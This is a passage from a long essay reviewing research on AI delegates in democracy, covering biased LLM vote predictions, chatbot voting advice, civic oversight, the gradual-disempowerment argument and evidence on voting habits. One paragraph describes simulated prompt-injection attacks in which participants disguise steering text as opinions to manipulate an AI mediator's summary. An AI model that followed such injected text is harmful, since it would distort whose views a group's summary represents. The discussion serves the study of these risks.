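Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found this pattern in predictions of real votes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model the profiles of people who had reported their votes in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. For 2020, both models were about 85% accurate, and their overall vote shares were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 points. Yet in all three elections Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points and overestimated it among women, so its predicted gap between the sexes was about three times the real one.

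Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of the respondents, so its errors were not random and repeating the question did not correct them. Instructions to be fair could increase the errors. Telling Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community raised its error for Native Americans in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though these estimates are rough because this was the smallest group, with 89 people. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut Claude's largest gender error by 42%, but leaving out race increased the errors between racial groups.

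Accuracy barely changed in any of these trials, so checking accuracy alone would not have shown which version of the delegate treated groups fairly. The profiles contained only race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, and a delegate that had interviewed its owner might stereotype less. But the owner still could not detect this kind of error by checking her own delegate, which may have voted exactly as she wished. Detecting it requires comparing the votes of a whole group's delegates with what the group's members want.

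### Chatbots as voting advisers

A similar skew can appear when people cast their own votes and only take advice. Germans have long used voting advice applications such as the Wahl-O-Mat, which use a published formula to compare a user's answers with the parties' positions. These tools mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics. Chatbots could reach the rest, because people already use them for other things.

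In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party for each of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave the model each voter's position on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to the voter. To judge the advice, they added up the distances between the voter and the party on the three issues, weighting each by its importance to the voter. A smaller total meant a better match. The parties' positions came from a survey of experts.

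Gemini recommended a better match than their chosen party to just over half of the voters, the same party to about a third, and a worse match to about 12%. The predicted improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. This is good evidence that AI can help people who now take part with little information, at least on these three issues.

But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters. The formula based on expert ratings would have recommended it to about 20%, and about 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% under the formula. Atkinson and Saproza suggest explanations, such as how often each party appears in the training data, but they cannot trace the cause. A popular chatbot could push many thousands of votes in the same direction, whereas a friend with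 an odd view of the parties misleads only a few people. The voters who gain most from the advice are probably the least able to notice the bias, because they know least about the parties.

### What 746 people thought of their delegates

The most direct test of how people feel about delegation comes from Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. Their *pluralistic agents* interview people and then argue for them in a discussion with other agents. The researchers recruited Americans through an online survey platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and analysed the responses of 746. Each person divided a budget among four priorities in some area of AI policy, such as privacy or education. Everyone went through three procedures in random order, each on a different topic:

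- In *direct discussion*, the person joined a group chat with four AI agents that played other members of the public. A further agent drafted the budget and revised it.
- With *pluralistic agents*, an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for him or her in the same kind of chat.
- With a *single AI*, one model interviewed the person, considered mock interviews with others and wrote the budget alone.

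Most people preferred to take part themselves. Satisfaction on a ten-point scale averaged 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. People rated direct discussion and pluralistic agents about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI.

Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the fairness gap. The 68% figure is consistent with the results of a longer questionnaire, but on the ten-point ratings, delegates closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap.

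Taking part also changed people's minds slightly more than delegating did. Participants reallocated an average of 15.4 percentage points of their preferred budget after a direct discussion, compared with 13.9 after a delegate spoke for them, a statistically significant difference. This result concerns opinions rather than skills, but it fits the older idea that having to defend their views makes people reconsider them.

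Participants mostly agreed that their delegates represented them accurately, but accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part. Some complained about a loss of agency, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Others found it hard to keep up with the bots in direct discussion and were glad to have help.

These ratings are limited evidence for either side of the debate. The people in the study had volunteered to take part, so they may enjoy participation more than the absent residents whom delegates would serve. The "direct" discussion was also with machines. When asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, which nobody in the study had experienced, participants split evenly.

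A separate experiment used simulated people in 5,947 discussions to test what gives a delegate influence. Delegates had more influence over the final budget if they spoke later in the round, or if their owners told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact percentages. The effects were modest. In a follow-up with only Gemini models, ten extra words per message brought the group's budget 0.36 percentage points closer to the owner's. But people who know about these tactics could use them in every decision, and the residents who understand the system best would gain the most. In the human study, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

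### Mediating between people instead of replacing them

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should help people deliberate, but should "inform and enable choices, not make them". Like supporters of AI delegates, they see a shortage of participation. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, and trained facilitators are expensive. AI could ask people to reflect before they post, group and summarise thousands of comments, and keep a large discussion civil, at little extra cost for each new participant.

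Their reason, which resembles Mill's, is that deliberation is valuable because it leads people to understand each other and revise what they want, and a machine cannot do that for them. So they would use AI to make information easier to get, but not to spare people the slow work of thinking through a disagreement. They also warn that users may prefer agreement to being challenged, and simple answers to subtle ones. If they are right, users' high satisfaction with delegates is weak evidence that delegation is good for them.

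The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, from 2024. Participants write down their opinions, the system drafts statements for the group, and the participants criticise the drafts. They often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. They had to state a view and judge a draft, which an AI delegate would have done for them.

Supporters of delegates are right to stress that mediation still depends on people taking part. As Anthis and colleagues point out, a human must make each contribution at the moment the system needs it. A mediator can make an evening meeting in the school hall more productive, or let people join from home, but it does nothing for a resident who does not join. Choosing mediation over delegates preserves more of the practice of citizenship but leaves many people unheard.

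AI mediators also need oversight. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports simulated attacks on AI mediation, based on data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom. In a *prompt injection*, a participant submits text that looks like an opinion but is written to steer the model that summarises the group's opinions. Attacks disguised as rational or procedural arguments worked better than those using emotional appeals or invented statistics, so the dangerous contributions may look the most reasonable.

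Jairo Gudiño-Rosero, who wrote the thesis, also suggests modelling politicians instead of citizens. He built agents for Swiss members of parliament from their public speeches, documents and votes between 2003 and 2023, and combined these agents into models of their parties. Citizens could use such models to look up what a party has actually stood for and on what evidence, and so hold politicians to account. He tested a narrower use, in which one party's agents drafted a common statement on a bill. The statements often reflected the range of views inside the party better than its official communications did, though mostly for parties of the left and centre. This approach needs no private data about voters, and citizens still decide for themselves.

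### Can people correct their delegates?

Accuracy studies compare a delegate's prediction with an answer that a person gave without it. To give that answer, the person had to think about the question, if only for a minute. In everyday use nobody would collect the answer, because the delegate is meant to make it unnecessary.

Lavi's scheme depends on owners stepping in when their agents go wrong. Majumdar and colleagues leave open whether citizens would keep the power to control the systems that represent them. Technical measures are part of the answer. Gudiño-Rosero argues that citizens should control the models, code and data behind their delegates. A city could also show owners how their delegates voted and delay the result until people have had time to object.

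The owner must also be able to use that control. The thesis describes the risk of *political deskilling*: people who trust their delegates may stop informing themselves, like the subjects of Mill's good despot. Their views may also change while the delegate continues to act on an old interview. A resident will probably notice if her delegate votes against the playground she asked for. She is much less likely to object to its vote on a storm drain, because she has no opinion of her own on it and would have to read the proposal to form one, which is the work she gave to the delegate.

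## The case that citizens' skills are not the main safeguard

Two groups of thinkers deny that overseeing AI depends mainly on ordinary citizens' skills. One holds that officials, lawyers, reporters and organised groups have always done most of the checking. The other holds that governments treat citizens well because they need them, however little those citizens know about politics. If either group is right, the imaginary city could stop holding meetings in its school halls and still keep its AI delegates in check.

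### How little a voter has to do

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter set out a minimal theory of democracy in which leaders compete for votes and the people accept or refuse them. He insisted that the people do not rule in any obvious sense, in a passage that the political scientists Achen and Bartels quote in *Democracy for realists* (2016).

If the parks are shabby and the buses late, a resident of the imaginary city would then need only to vote against the council that bought the system. She would not have to read the delegates' rankings or know how a company trained the delegates. This works only if an elected council is accountable for the system and she casts that vote herself.

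The theory asks little of voters because, like the subjects of Mill's good despot, they have little reason to do more. The economist Anthony Downs traced this to the tiny effect of a single vote, as Zaller (2003) explains in *A New Standard of News Quality*. For a voter who cares only about the result:

expected gain from better information = chance that one vote decides the election × value of the better result

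If a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $10,000 to her, an evening of reading about the choices is worth at most one cent. By the same arithmetic, she shouldn't vote either, and Zaller concedes that theorists who reason this way still struggle to explain why people do.

Achen and Bartels doubt that voters can do even the one job Schumpeter gives them well, because they punish leaders for things no leader controls. They estimate that Al Gore, the candidate of the party in power, lost seven states in the 2000 US presidential election because voters were angry about drought and heavy rain. They also report that New Jersey voters punished Woodrow Wilson for shark attacks in 1916, though the political scientists Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall dispute that finding. LSE's *Book Review* (2017) complains that all their case studies are American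 and many are badly dated.

Knowing a little more about politics does not reliably help people get the facts right. The US budget deficit fell by more than half during Bill Clinton's first term, but most Republicans in a 1996 survey thought it had grown. Moderately well-informed Republicans were further from the truth than the least informed, because they knew enough to tell what their side would like to be true.

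If voters have never been able to tell bad luck from bad government, AI cannot take that skill from them. But elections would then also be a poor check on AI. A resident who blames the mayor for a drought is unlikely to work out whether her neighbourhood lost a vote fairly or because its AI delegates were biased.

Achen and Bartels call ballots "one rather limited source of clout" and think that ordinary people's interests count only when unions, consumer groups, churches and neighbourhood associations are politically active, well funded and answerable to their members. Their evidence suggests that oversight needs organised citizens rather than well-informed ones, but this kind of organisation is also part of civic capacity.

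Many people also don't want to be more involved in political decisions. The political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that this is the last thing Americans want. They found that two-thirds of Americans wanted ordinary people to have more influence at the expense of elected officials, but they preferred not to do much of the work themselves.

The title refers to stealth bombers, which can show up on radar when somebody wants them to. According to a summary by the European Center for Populism Studies, people want a government that becomes visible and accountable on the rare occasions when they care. An AI delegate seems to suit such people, provided they still know how to take over on those occasions.

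### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that the US Congress was supervising federal agencies in a way that scholars had overlooked, even though it seemed to be neglecting that duty.

Under *police-patrol oversight*, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. Under *fire-alarm oversight*, they make it easy for people harmed by an agency to complain. In the MIT lecture course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik says this requires access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court, and help for people who want to act together.

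McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") over inspecting agencies' decisions themselves ("police patrols") because patrols waste effort. A patrol covers only a small sample of an agency's decisions, most of them harmless, and misses many violations. A complaint directs legislators to a decision that has upset somebody, and they can take credit for fixing it. Agencies may also behave better because they know that somebody might complain.

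The imaginary city could use either method. For a patrol, an auditor might pick 500 delegates at random each year, interview their owners and compare their answers with the delegates' votes. For an alarm, the city might let every resident see how her delegate voted, object to the vote, and go to court if the city ignored her objection.

The sociologist Michael Schudson based a theory of citizenship on a similar division of labour. In *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, a talk at MIT, Schudson (1998) argued that the ideal of the well-informed citizen is fairly recent. Voters in colonial Virginia announced their choice in front of the sheriff, and their candidate then treated them to a glass of rum punch. In the mid-nineteenth century, Americans voted for their party much as people now support a college team. Between about 1880 and 1910, reformers remade elections for voters who would study the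 issues. Turnout had routinely been 75 to 80%, but it had fallen below 50% by the 1920s.

Schudson's alternative is the *monitorial citizen*, who scans the headlines and acts when something is wrong. He compares such citizens to parents at a swimming pool, who look idle but are ready to move if a child gets into trouble. He thinks expecting everyone to study every issue is like expecting people to live as if always camping, lighting fires with two sticks.

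He also describes how a few people can check a government for everyone else through the courts, where a citizen with a good lawyer need not persuade a majority of voters. The US Supreme Court considered civil rights or civil liberties in 2 of its 160 opinions in 1935, and in 66 of 132 in 1989.

Even so, Schudson leaves the public something to learn. American cities long ago replaced volunteer firefighters with professionals, but he thinks everyone still needs to understand basic fire safety and know how to call for help. (It is also useful if the parents at the pool can swim.)

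### When the alarm fails

Zaller applied the idea of alarms to journalism. He thought popular news should leave people alone most of the time and sound a loud alarm about a few urgent problems. Bennett (2003), in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*, replied that the news already worked this way, but badly.

Many of the news media's alarms were false. In the early 1990s, American television carried more and more stories about violent crimes while the murder rate was falling. Politicians took up the subject, and states passed harsh sentencing laws that had little demonstrable effect on crime. Bennett argued that audiences stop listening after enough false alarms.

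Other problems set off no alarm because reporters mostly notice a problem when officials fight over it in public. A problem that suits all the officials can go unreported. Bennett's example is the many seats in Congress that are not seriously contested, an arrangement that incumbents and many interest groups like. A council that is proud of its AI delegates, and the company that sells them, would have just as little reason to complain.

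An alarm works only if somebody notices the fault, other people can judge whether it is real, and enough of them then act. The numbers involved may be small, but they matter. Suppose that a fault harms *n* people, and that each of them independently has the same chance *q* of spotting it and complaining effectively. Then:

chance of at least one effective complaint = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| People harmed | If 1 person in 1,000 can raise the alarm | If 1 person in 10,000 can |
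|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 200 | 18% | 2% |

A city can get by with very few capable residents when a fault harms 10,000 people. If it harms only the 200 who live on the city's north side, probably none of them will raise the alarm even before any skills have faded, and after a tenfold loss of skill almost certainly none will. Real neighbours talk to one another, so their chances of raising the alarm are not independent, and one knowledgeable member of a tenants' association can look out for all the others. This is another reason to think that organisation matters more than the average resident's skill.

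Alarms also don't work when delegates misjudge one group more than another, because no owner can see that from her own delegate alone. The city would have to pay for a patrol to detect it.

Oversight doesn't require everyone to be good at politics, because a society can train auditors, reporters and public-interest lawyers to do it, much as it trains surgeons. The erosion argument is more persuasive about what happens after these specialists find a fault. If the council wants to keep the system, a critical report will achieve little unless residents understand it well enough to support it and the council has some reason to care about their support.

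### Why governments need people

One reason to doubt that citizens' skills are the main safeguard is that citizens also have leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people control large institutions in two ways but notice only the first. They exercise explicit control on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They also have implicit control, because the institutions cannot run without them. For example, a government that needs workers has to keep them fed, however people vote.

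Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may be the more important of the two, but hard to appreciate because no society has ever been without it. They cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A state has a reason to build schools if it needs educated workers, and to extend political rights if it needs a motivated army. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the secret police.

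They then consider what would happen if AI could do this work instead.

| Whom the state needs | How they hold it in check | What changes if AI replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | They can strike, or work badly | Production carries on without them |
| Taxpayers | The state loses revenue if they do badly | Revenue comes from the profits of AI |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders, or let a government fall | Machines watch the population and use force |
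| Officials and judges | They use their own judgement when they apply the law | AI drafts, interprets and applies the law |

All of this could happen without a conspiracy. Governments would automate because rival states were doing so, because it was cheaper, and because AI systems, if properly controlled, do not take bribes or build up power of their own. The results might look good for years, with less crime and better public services.

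Kulveit and colleagues argue that explicit control would weaken too. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Citizens would find it harder to criticise decisions they could not understand. The government would also have less to lose by ignoring them or cutting back their rights.

That last step is the least obvious, because a government that loses an election normally has to leave office whether or not it needs its citizens. But it leaves because officials, judges and soldiers accept the result, so on this reading the vote depends on their power to refuse a ruler who wants to stay. If machines did most of their work, far fewer people would have that power.

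The state could make up for lost wages by taxing the profits of AI and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for money, instead of the state depending on them.

Their argument leaves room for doubt about how much leverage can achieve by itself. Rulers relied on peasants' labour for thousands of years and seldom gave them a say in government. Peasants were scattered, and a single village that refused to work was easy to punish. Industrialisation may have helped by bringing workers together in factories and cities, where they could form unions and stop production on which the whole country relied. People need some organisation before they can use their leverage, so part of civic capacity again belongs in the explanation.

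The two approaches also lead to different advice. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates among the possible remedies because a faithful delegate could argue for its owner faster than any human could. Someone who worries about citizens' leverage may therefore welcome a tool that someone who worries about their skills would want to keep out of public meetings.

### The oil comparison

No state has yet replaced its workers with AI, so Kulveit and colleagues look for a precedent in *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens. They argue that such states can ignore the public. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite.

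The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But dictatorship may explain the reliance on oil, since a badly run dictatorship may never have developed any other industry.

To get round this problem, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced any oil. They found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) answered in *The Big Oil Change* that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, so governments could not have used it to free themselves from their citizens. When they reanalysed the same data, they found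 harm to democracy after governments had taken control of their oil.

Andersen and Ross's answer fits the leverage argument well, because what mattered was who received the money. But scholars have not settled the dispute, and oil does not inevitably end a democracy. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it is a poor test of lost leverage because its government still taxes people heavily and depends on their work.

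AI might also reduce a state's need for its citizens far more than oil does. Oil can replace taxes, but an oil state still needs soldiers, teachers and clerks, even if it hires some of them from abroad. A state with sufficiently capable AI might need few people for any of these jobs. So even if oil did no harm to democracy, that would be only weak evidence that AI won't. A state that relied on AI would still depend on somebody, most likely the companies that owned the AI systems, and those companies might not want what citizens want.

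The comparison with rentier states also mixes two explanations that people in this debate try to separate, the loss of leverage and the loss of civic capacity. If untaxed people lose interest in politics, they lose both. A rentier state may ignore its citizens because it doesn't need them, because they have stopped watching it, or for both reasons.

### Two imaginary countries

Since real cases mix skill with leverage, it helps to imagine countries that have only one of them.

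In Verrin, people are very skilled at politics. They read budgets, run active associations and know how to appeal against any decision. But AI does nearly all the work, the owners of AI pay nearly all the tax, and machines make up most of the police and the army.

In Korda, people have left public business to AI delegates for thirty years. Hardly anyone can read a budget or has ever spoken at a meeting. But the people still drive the trains, pay taxes and serve in the army.

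Both countries use AI to decide who gets disability benefits, and in both the AI wrongly refuses some applicants. What happens next depends on whether the fault is easy to see and whether the government wants to fix it.

| The fault | Verrin: skill, no leverage | Korda: leverage, no skill |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see, and the government wants to fix it | Government fixes it | Government fixes it |
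| Hard to see, and the government would want to fix it | Citizens find it and the government fixes it | It continues because nobody finds it |
| Easy to see, but the government saves money by it | Citizens protest, and the government can ignore them | Strikes or unrest force the government to act |
| Hard to see, and the government saves money by it | Citizens expose it, and the government can ignore them | It continues because nobody finds it |

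The two explanations differ in the middle rows. Skill matters most when the government means well but doesn't know what is wrong, and leverage when everybody knows what is wrong but the government prefers not to fix it. In the last row, citizens need both skill and leverage.

Elections could change the entries for Verrin. If the government still has to leave office when it loses, Verrin's able citizens can campaign against it and win. Leverage would then matter less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. If they are right, Verrin will keep holding elections, but the results will make less and less difference. Korda's victory may also achieve less than it seems to. Strikers can force a government to act, but if they don't understand the benefits system, they may accept a one-off payment and leave the software as it is.

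Delegating collective decisions to AI moves a country towards Korda. Residents whose AI delegates vote for them still drive trains and pay taxes, so they keep their leverage, though delegation may weaken their skills. Automating their jobs weakens their leverage and leaves their skills intact. The erosion argument and the leverage argument are therefore about different uses of AI, and a country could adopt both uses at once.

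People who claim disability or unemployment benefits are already in a somewhat similar position to the citizens of Verrin, since most of them pay little tax and have no work to withhold. When they defeat a government over a faulty algorithm, they show that a group with little leverage of its own can win. But they win in courts run by human judges, in countries whose governments still need most of their other citizens, so their victories cannot show what would happen in Verrin.

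## Does voting once make people vote again?

According to the erosion argument, people keep their civic capacity by using it. This is easiest to test for voting, because public records in many American states show who voted in each election, and researchers can follow the same people for decades. If voting once makes people more likely to vote again, each spring that residents leave the voting to their AI delegates would make them a little less likely to vote themselves the next spring.

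### Why regular voters prove little

People who voted in the last election are much more likely to vote in this one than people who didn't, but they may just have been more interested in politics all along. To show that voting is habit-forming, researchers need to compare people who were equally inclined to vote, only some of whom did. If those who voted are then more likely to vote in the next election, voting itself made the difference, as Coppock and Green explain in *Is Voting Habit Forming?* (2016).

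Nobody can order a random half of the electorate to vote. But researchers can send letters to a random half, or use an accident of birth or weather that brings some people to the polls and leaves similar people at home. They then compare the two groups at a later election:

effect of one vote on a later vote = later gap in turnout ÷ first gap in turnout

Coppock and Green work through an example from Michigan in *Measuring the Habit-forming Effects of Voting*, a summary of their research. Before the August 2006 primary, researchers mailed some voters a record of whether they had voted before and told them the researchers would check again. Turnout was 31% among people who got no letter and 36% among those who did, so about 5 in every 100 recipients voted because of the letter. In the August 2010 primary, turnout was still 0.8 points higher among recipients. If that gap is entirely due to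 the people who voted in 2006 because of the letter, voting then made them 16 percentage points more likely to vote in 2010 (0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.16).

This calculation assumes that the letter affected the 2010 primary only by getting people to vote in 2006. If some recipients still worried four years later that somebody was checking on them, part of the 16 points is not due to habit. The result also applies only to people who voted in 2006 because of the letter, not to those who would have voted anyway or those who would not have voted either way.

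### Letters and canvassers

In *Voting May Be Habit-Forming*, Gerber, Green and Shachar (2003) ran the first direct test of whether voting once makes people vote again, with 25,200 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut. Before the November 1998 election, they sent some of these people letters urging them to vote, visited others at home to urge them in person, and did not contact a control group. They then checked who voted in the local election a year later. They estimated that voting in 1998 raised a person's chance of voting in 1999 by 46.7 percentage points.

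Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects, and some have found none. Coppock and Green followed the participants in three large experiments, including one in Michigan in 2006 that used letters to get people to vote. The most forceful letter warned people that their neighbours would be shown their voting records. Coppock and Green combined the results for all the letters and estimated that voting in the August primary made people 11 percentage points more likely to vote that November, 13.5 points more likely to vote in the August 2008 primary, and 8.9 points more likely to vote in the August 2012 primary.

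But the letters had no clear effect on turnout in any November election after 2006. Most of these people would have voted in November anyway, which left little room for an increase. Still, the letters seem to have encouraged a habit of voting in primaries more than a habit of voting in every election.

The other two experiments also gave uneven results. In Michigan, voting in the November 2007 local elections raised people's chance of voting in a presidential primary two months later by 34 percentage points, but the effect became erratic after 2008. In Illinois, people who voted in an April 2009 special election for Congress because of a letter were 40 percentage points more likely to vote in the April 2011 local elections.

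To test whether people were just remembering the letters, the Michigan researchers sent some of the 2007 recipients an updated record before the 2008 presidential election. This reminder had no effect on turnout. That makes memory a less likely explanation, although an effect would be hard to detect in a presidential election because most of these people vote in those anyway.

### Turning eighteen in time

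Researchers can also use birthdays, rather than letters, to test whether voting once makes people vote again. Someone who turns 18 the day before an election can vote in it, while someone who turns 18 the day after has to wait for the next one. The two should otherwise be much alike.

*Persistence in Political Participation* (Meredith, 2009) compared Californians who were just old enough to vote in the 2000 presidential election with those who were just too young. Those who were old enough were more likely to vote in 2004. According to Coppock and Green, the results imply that voting in 2000 raised the chance of voting four years later by about 7 percentage points.

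They then applied the method to the voting records of 17 states. In Florida, people born on each day just before the voting-age cutoff for 2008 cast about 250 votes in that year's election, and people born just after it cast none. In 2012, when both groups could vote, the older group cast about 25 more votes per birthday. Dividing 25 by 250 gives an estimate that voting in 2008 raised a person's chance of voting in 2012 by about 10 percentage points.

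Florida is typical. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2016)*, a list of corrections that leaves the original paper's conclusions unchanged, reports an average effect of 10.1 points across 384 pairs of general elections. But the effect of voting in 2008 on voting in 2012 ranged from about 7 points in New York to 20 in Arkansas. A few estimates for other years exceed 100 points, which is impossible. They come from midterm elections, in which so few 18-year-olds vote that the estimates are very imprecise.

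In general elections, the effect hardly faded. People who were just old enough to vote in 1992 were still more likely to vote in 2012 than people who had been just too young, and on average the effect shrank by less than a percentage point per decade. In the letter experiments, whose participants were mostly older, the effects wore off. Coppock and Green suggest that people may form habits especially quickly at 18.

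If they are right, the residents who get an AI delegate with their first vote have the most to lose. But the age-cutoff results contradict the Michigan experiment on one point, because being old enough to vote in one primary had no detectable effect on voting in later primaries.

In *Early voting experiences and habit formation*, Dinas, Valentim and colleagues (2023) compared people whose first election was presidential with people whose first was a midterm. Each group was more likely to vote in and take an interest in the kind of election it had started with. If habits are this specific, a city that hands its participatory budget to AI delegates would mainly weaken the habit of voting on the budget, and residents might keep turning out to elect the council.

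### No habit in Britain

*Downstream Effects of Voting on Turnout and Political Preferences* (Jessen, Kuehnle and Wagner, 2021) applied the same method to UK surveys covering seven general elections from 1992 to 2017 and found no effect. Being old enough led 53% of young people to vote in their first election, but at the next three elections they were no more likely to vote than people who had just missed the cutoff. The data rule out an increase in later turnout of more than 1.5 percentage points. Since only about half of the eligible group had voted the first time, voting once can have raised a person's chance of voting again by at most about 3 points.

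These estimates depend partly on how researchers draw the comparison. Few people are born within days of a cutoff, so researchers include birthdays further away and fit a trend on each side. Coppock and Green included birthdays up to a year away, and Jessen and colleagues up to four years. A wider window adds people but makes the answer depend more on the shape of the trend. With straight trend lines, early eligibility even appears to have lowered British turnout at the next election by 3 points. With curved lines, the effect is no longer statistically significant. None of the versions shows a lasting increase.

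Other researchers have also struggled to find a voting habit in Norway, Sweden, Finland, Switzerland and Brazil. *Does the age of first vote affect future voting and political attitudes?*, the British study in the Journal of Politics, suggests that the American effect comes from the trouble of registering, which an American who votes at 18 has already gone through. *Voting Rules, Turnout, and Economic Policies*, a review by Cantoni, Pons and Schäfer (2024), supports part of this explanation. It finds that registration requirements have particularly large effects on turnout, while going to vote is generally less of a burden.

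Everyone in the New Haven, Michigan and Illinois experiments had already registered, so registration can't be the whole explanation. The letters and visits must have changed something else. But the British result is a good reason not to assume that a 10-point effect applies everywhere, especially in a city that enrols every resident automatically.

### Growing up, or getting used to voting

The sociologist Maciej Górecki doubts that experience of voting matters much anywhere. He argues that turnout rises through early adulthood because people settle down, buy homes and send children to school, which gives them more reason to care about public policy. People also gain experience of elections over the same years, so it is easy to overestimate the effect of that experience.

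To separate the two, Górecki looked at Swiss women, who got the vote only in 1971. Many of them were well into adulthood by their first national election, while men of their age had been voting for decades. If practice mattered, the women's turnout should have followed a different pattern, but he found nothing distinctive about it, according to Democratic Audit's *Studies of turnout as a ‘habit’ seem to overestimate the significance*.

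This is a reasonable explanation of why 40-year-olds vote more than 20-year-olds. It does not explain the American birthday results, because people born a few days apart grow up at the same rate. The Swiss evidence also comes from a single election, and the novelty of voting may have made up for the women's lack of practice. Coppock and Green cite research showing that American women who turned 21 before they got the vote in 1920 still voted at lower rates long afterwards. But growing up in a country that kept them out of politics may also have discouraged those women in other ways.

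### Rain on election day

The largest estimates come from *Habit Formation in Voting* (Fujiwara, Meng and Vogl, 2016), which matched daily rainfall to turnout in American counties at presidential elections from 1952 to 2012. Rain suits this question because it keeps some people at home, campaigns can't prepare for it long in advance, and it is over by the next election.

"Habit Formation in Voting: Evidence from Rainy Elections" found that when rain had lowered a county's turnout by 1 point, turnout at the next presidential election was 0.6 to 1.0 points lower. Turnout at an election was unrelated to rain on the day of the following election, or to rain in the two weeks before and after its own election day, which suggests the result isn't just due to rainy counties voting less.

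An effect of 60 to 100 points is six to ten times Coppock and Green's average. At the top of that range, one wet election day would lower a county's turnout permanently. The effect may be larger partly because rain falls on a whole county at once. A resident who stays at home may affect her neighbours, who then have fewer people to walk to the polls with or talk to about the result. Fujiwara and colleagues estimate that this could multiply the individual effect by up to 1.7, but they base that figure on earlier, larger estimates of individual habit. If the individual effect is only 10 points, the influence of neighbours would have to multiply it by at least six, which is hard to believe.

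### What a delegate's vote would leave out

Whether delegation breaks the habit depends on what creates it. Gerber and colleagues proposed that voting might change a person's political surroundings, general attitudes to politics, feelings about voting or self-image. Coppock (2015), in *Experiments and eligibility cutoffs show that voting is habit forming*, adds that voting may be easier the second time, and leaves open whether the habit comes from greater interest or less effort. The experiments all involved people who cast their own ballots, so the last column of this table is a reasoned guess.

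| Possible source of the habit | When a resident votes | When an AI delegate votes for her |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | She learns where to go and how the ballot works | She learns to use the delegate, which makes delegating easier next time |
| Satisfaction | She enjoys taking part and wants to do it again | Little, because she does nothing on the day |
| Self-image | She starts to think of herself as a voter | Perhaps a little, if she feels that the vote is hers |
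| Interest | She pays more attention to politics | Perhaps some, when the delegate interviews her |
| Party contact | Campaigns see that she voted and contact her again | The same, if public records count her as a voter |

Of the sources of the voting habit, party contact is the one delegation would disturb least, but it seems to contribute little. If it were important, the habit should be much stronger in closely contested states, where presidential campaigns spend most of their money. Coppock and Green found it only about 3 points stronger there, and the difference shrank and was not statistically significant when they also counted states with close midterm races. They also cite a Wisconsin experiment in which a letter urging people to vote in a 2012 recall election raised their chance of getting campaign mail later that year by 8 points. The letter made almost no difference to phone calls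 or visits, which are better at getting people to vote.

Fujiwara and colleagues think satisfaction is the most likely explanation. They argue that their results do not come from lasting changes in how hard it is to vote, or from changes in voters' beliefs about the chance that one vote decides an election. Interest seems a weaker explanation, at least in Britain, where young people's attachment to a party rose after their first election and then faded.

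If satisfaction brings people back to vote, a delegate's vote would do very little to maintain the habit, even if it matched the resident's wishes perfectly. Using the delegate might also become habitual, because a resident who has set it up once can use it again with no effort, while voting herself would mean reading the proposals again. A city could preserve more of the voting habit by having the delegate draft a ballot that the resident must check and cast.

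### How far a fall in turnout would spread

Suppose that delegates reduce the share of residents who vote for themselves by 20 percentage points. Habit could make this worse, because some people who skip one vote will be less inclined to cast the next. If *h* is the share of a fall in turnout that carries over to the following election, then:

fall at this election = new fall + *h* × fall at the last election

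At Coppock and Green's average, *h* is 0.1. If the city tries delegates once and then withdraws them, turnout is 20 points lower that spring, 2 points lower the next and 0.2 points lower the spring after. If it keeps them, the drop grows from 20 points in the first year to 22 in the second, then levels off at 20 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 22.2.

| Estimate of the carry-over | *h* | One-time fall of 20: effect on the next vote | Lasting fall of 20: eventual size |
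|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, at most | 0.03 | 0.6 points | 20.6 points |
| Average in 17 American states | 0.10 | 2 points | 22.2 points |
| New Haven | 0.47 | 9.3 points | 37.5 points |
| Rain, lower end | 0.60 | 12 points | 50 points |

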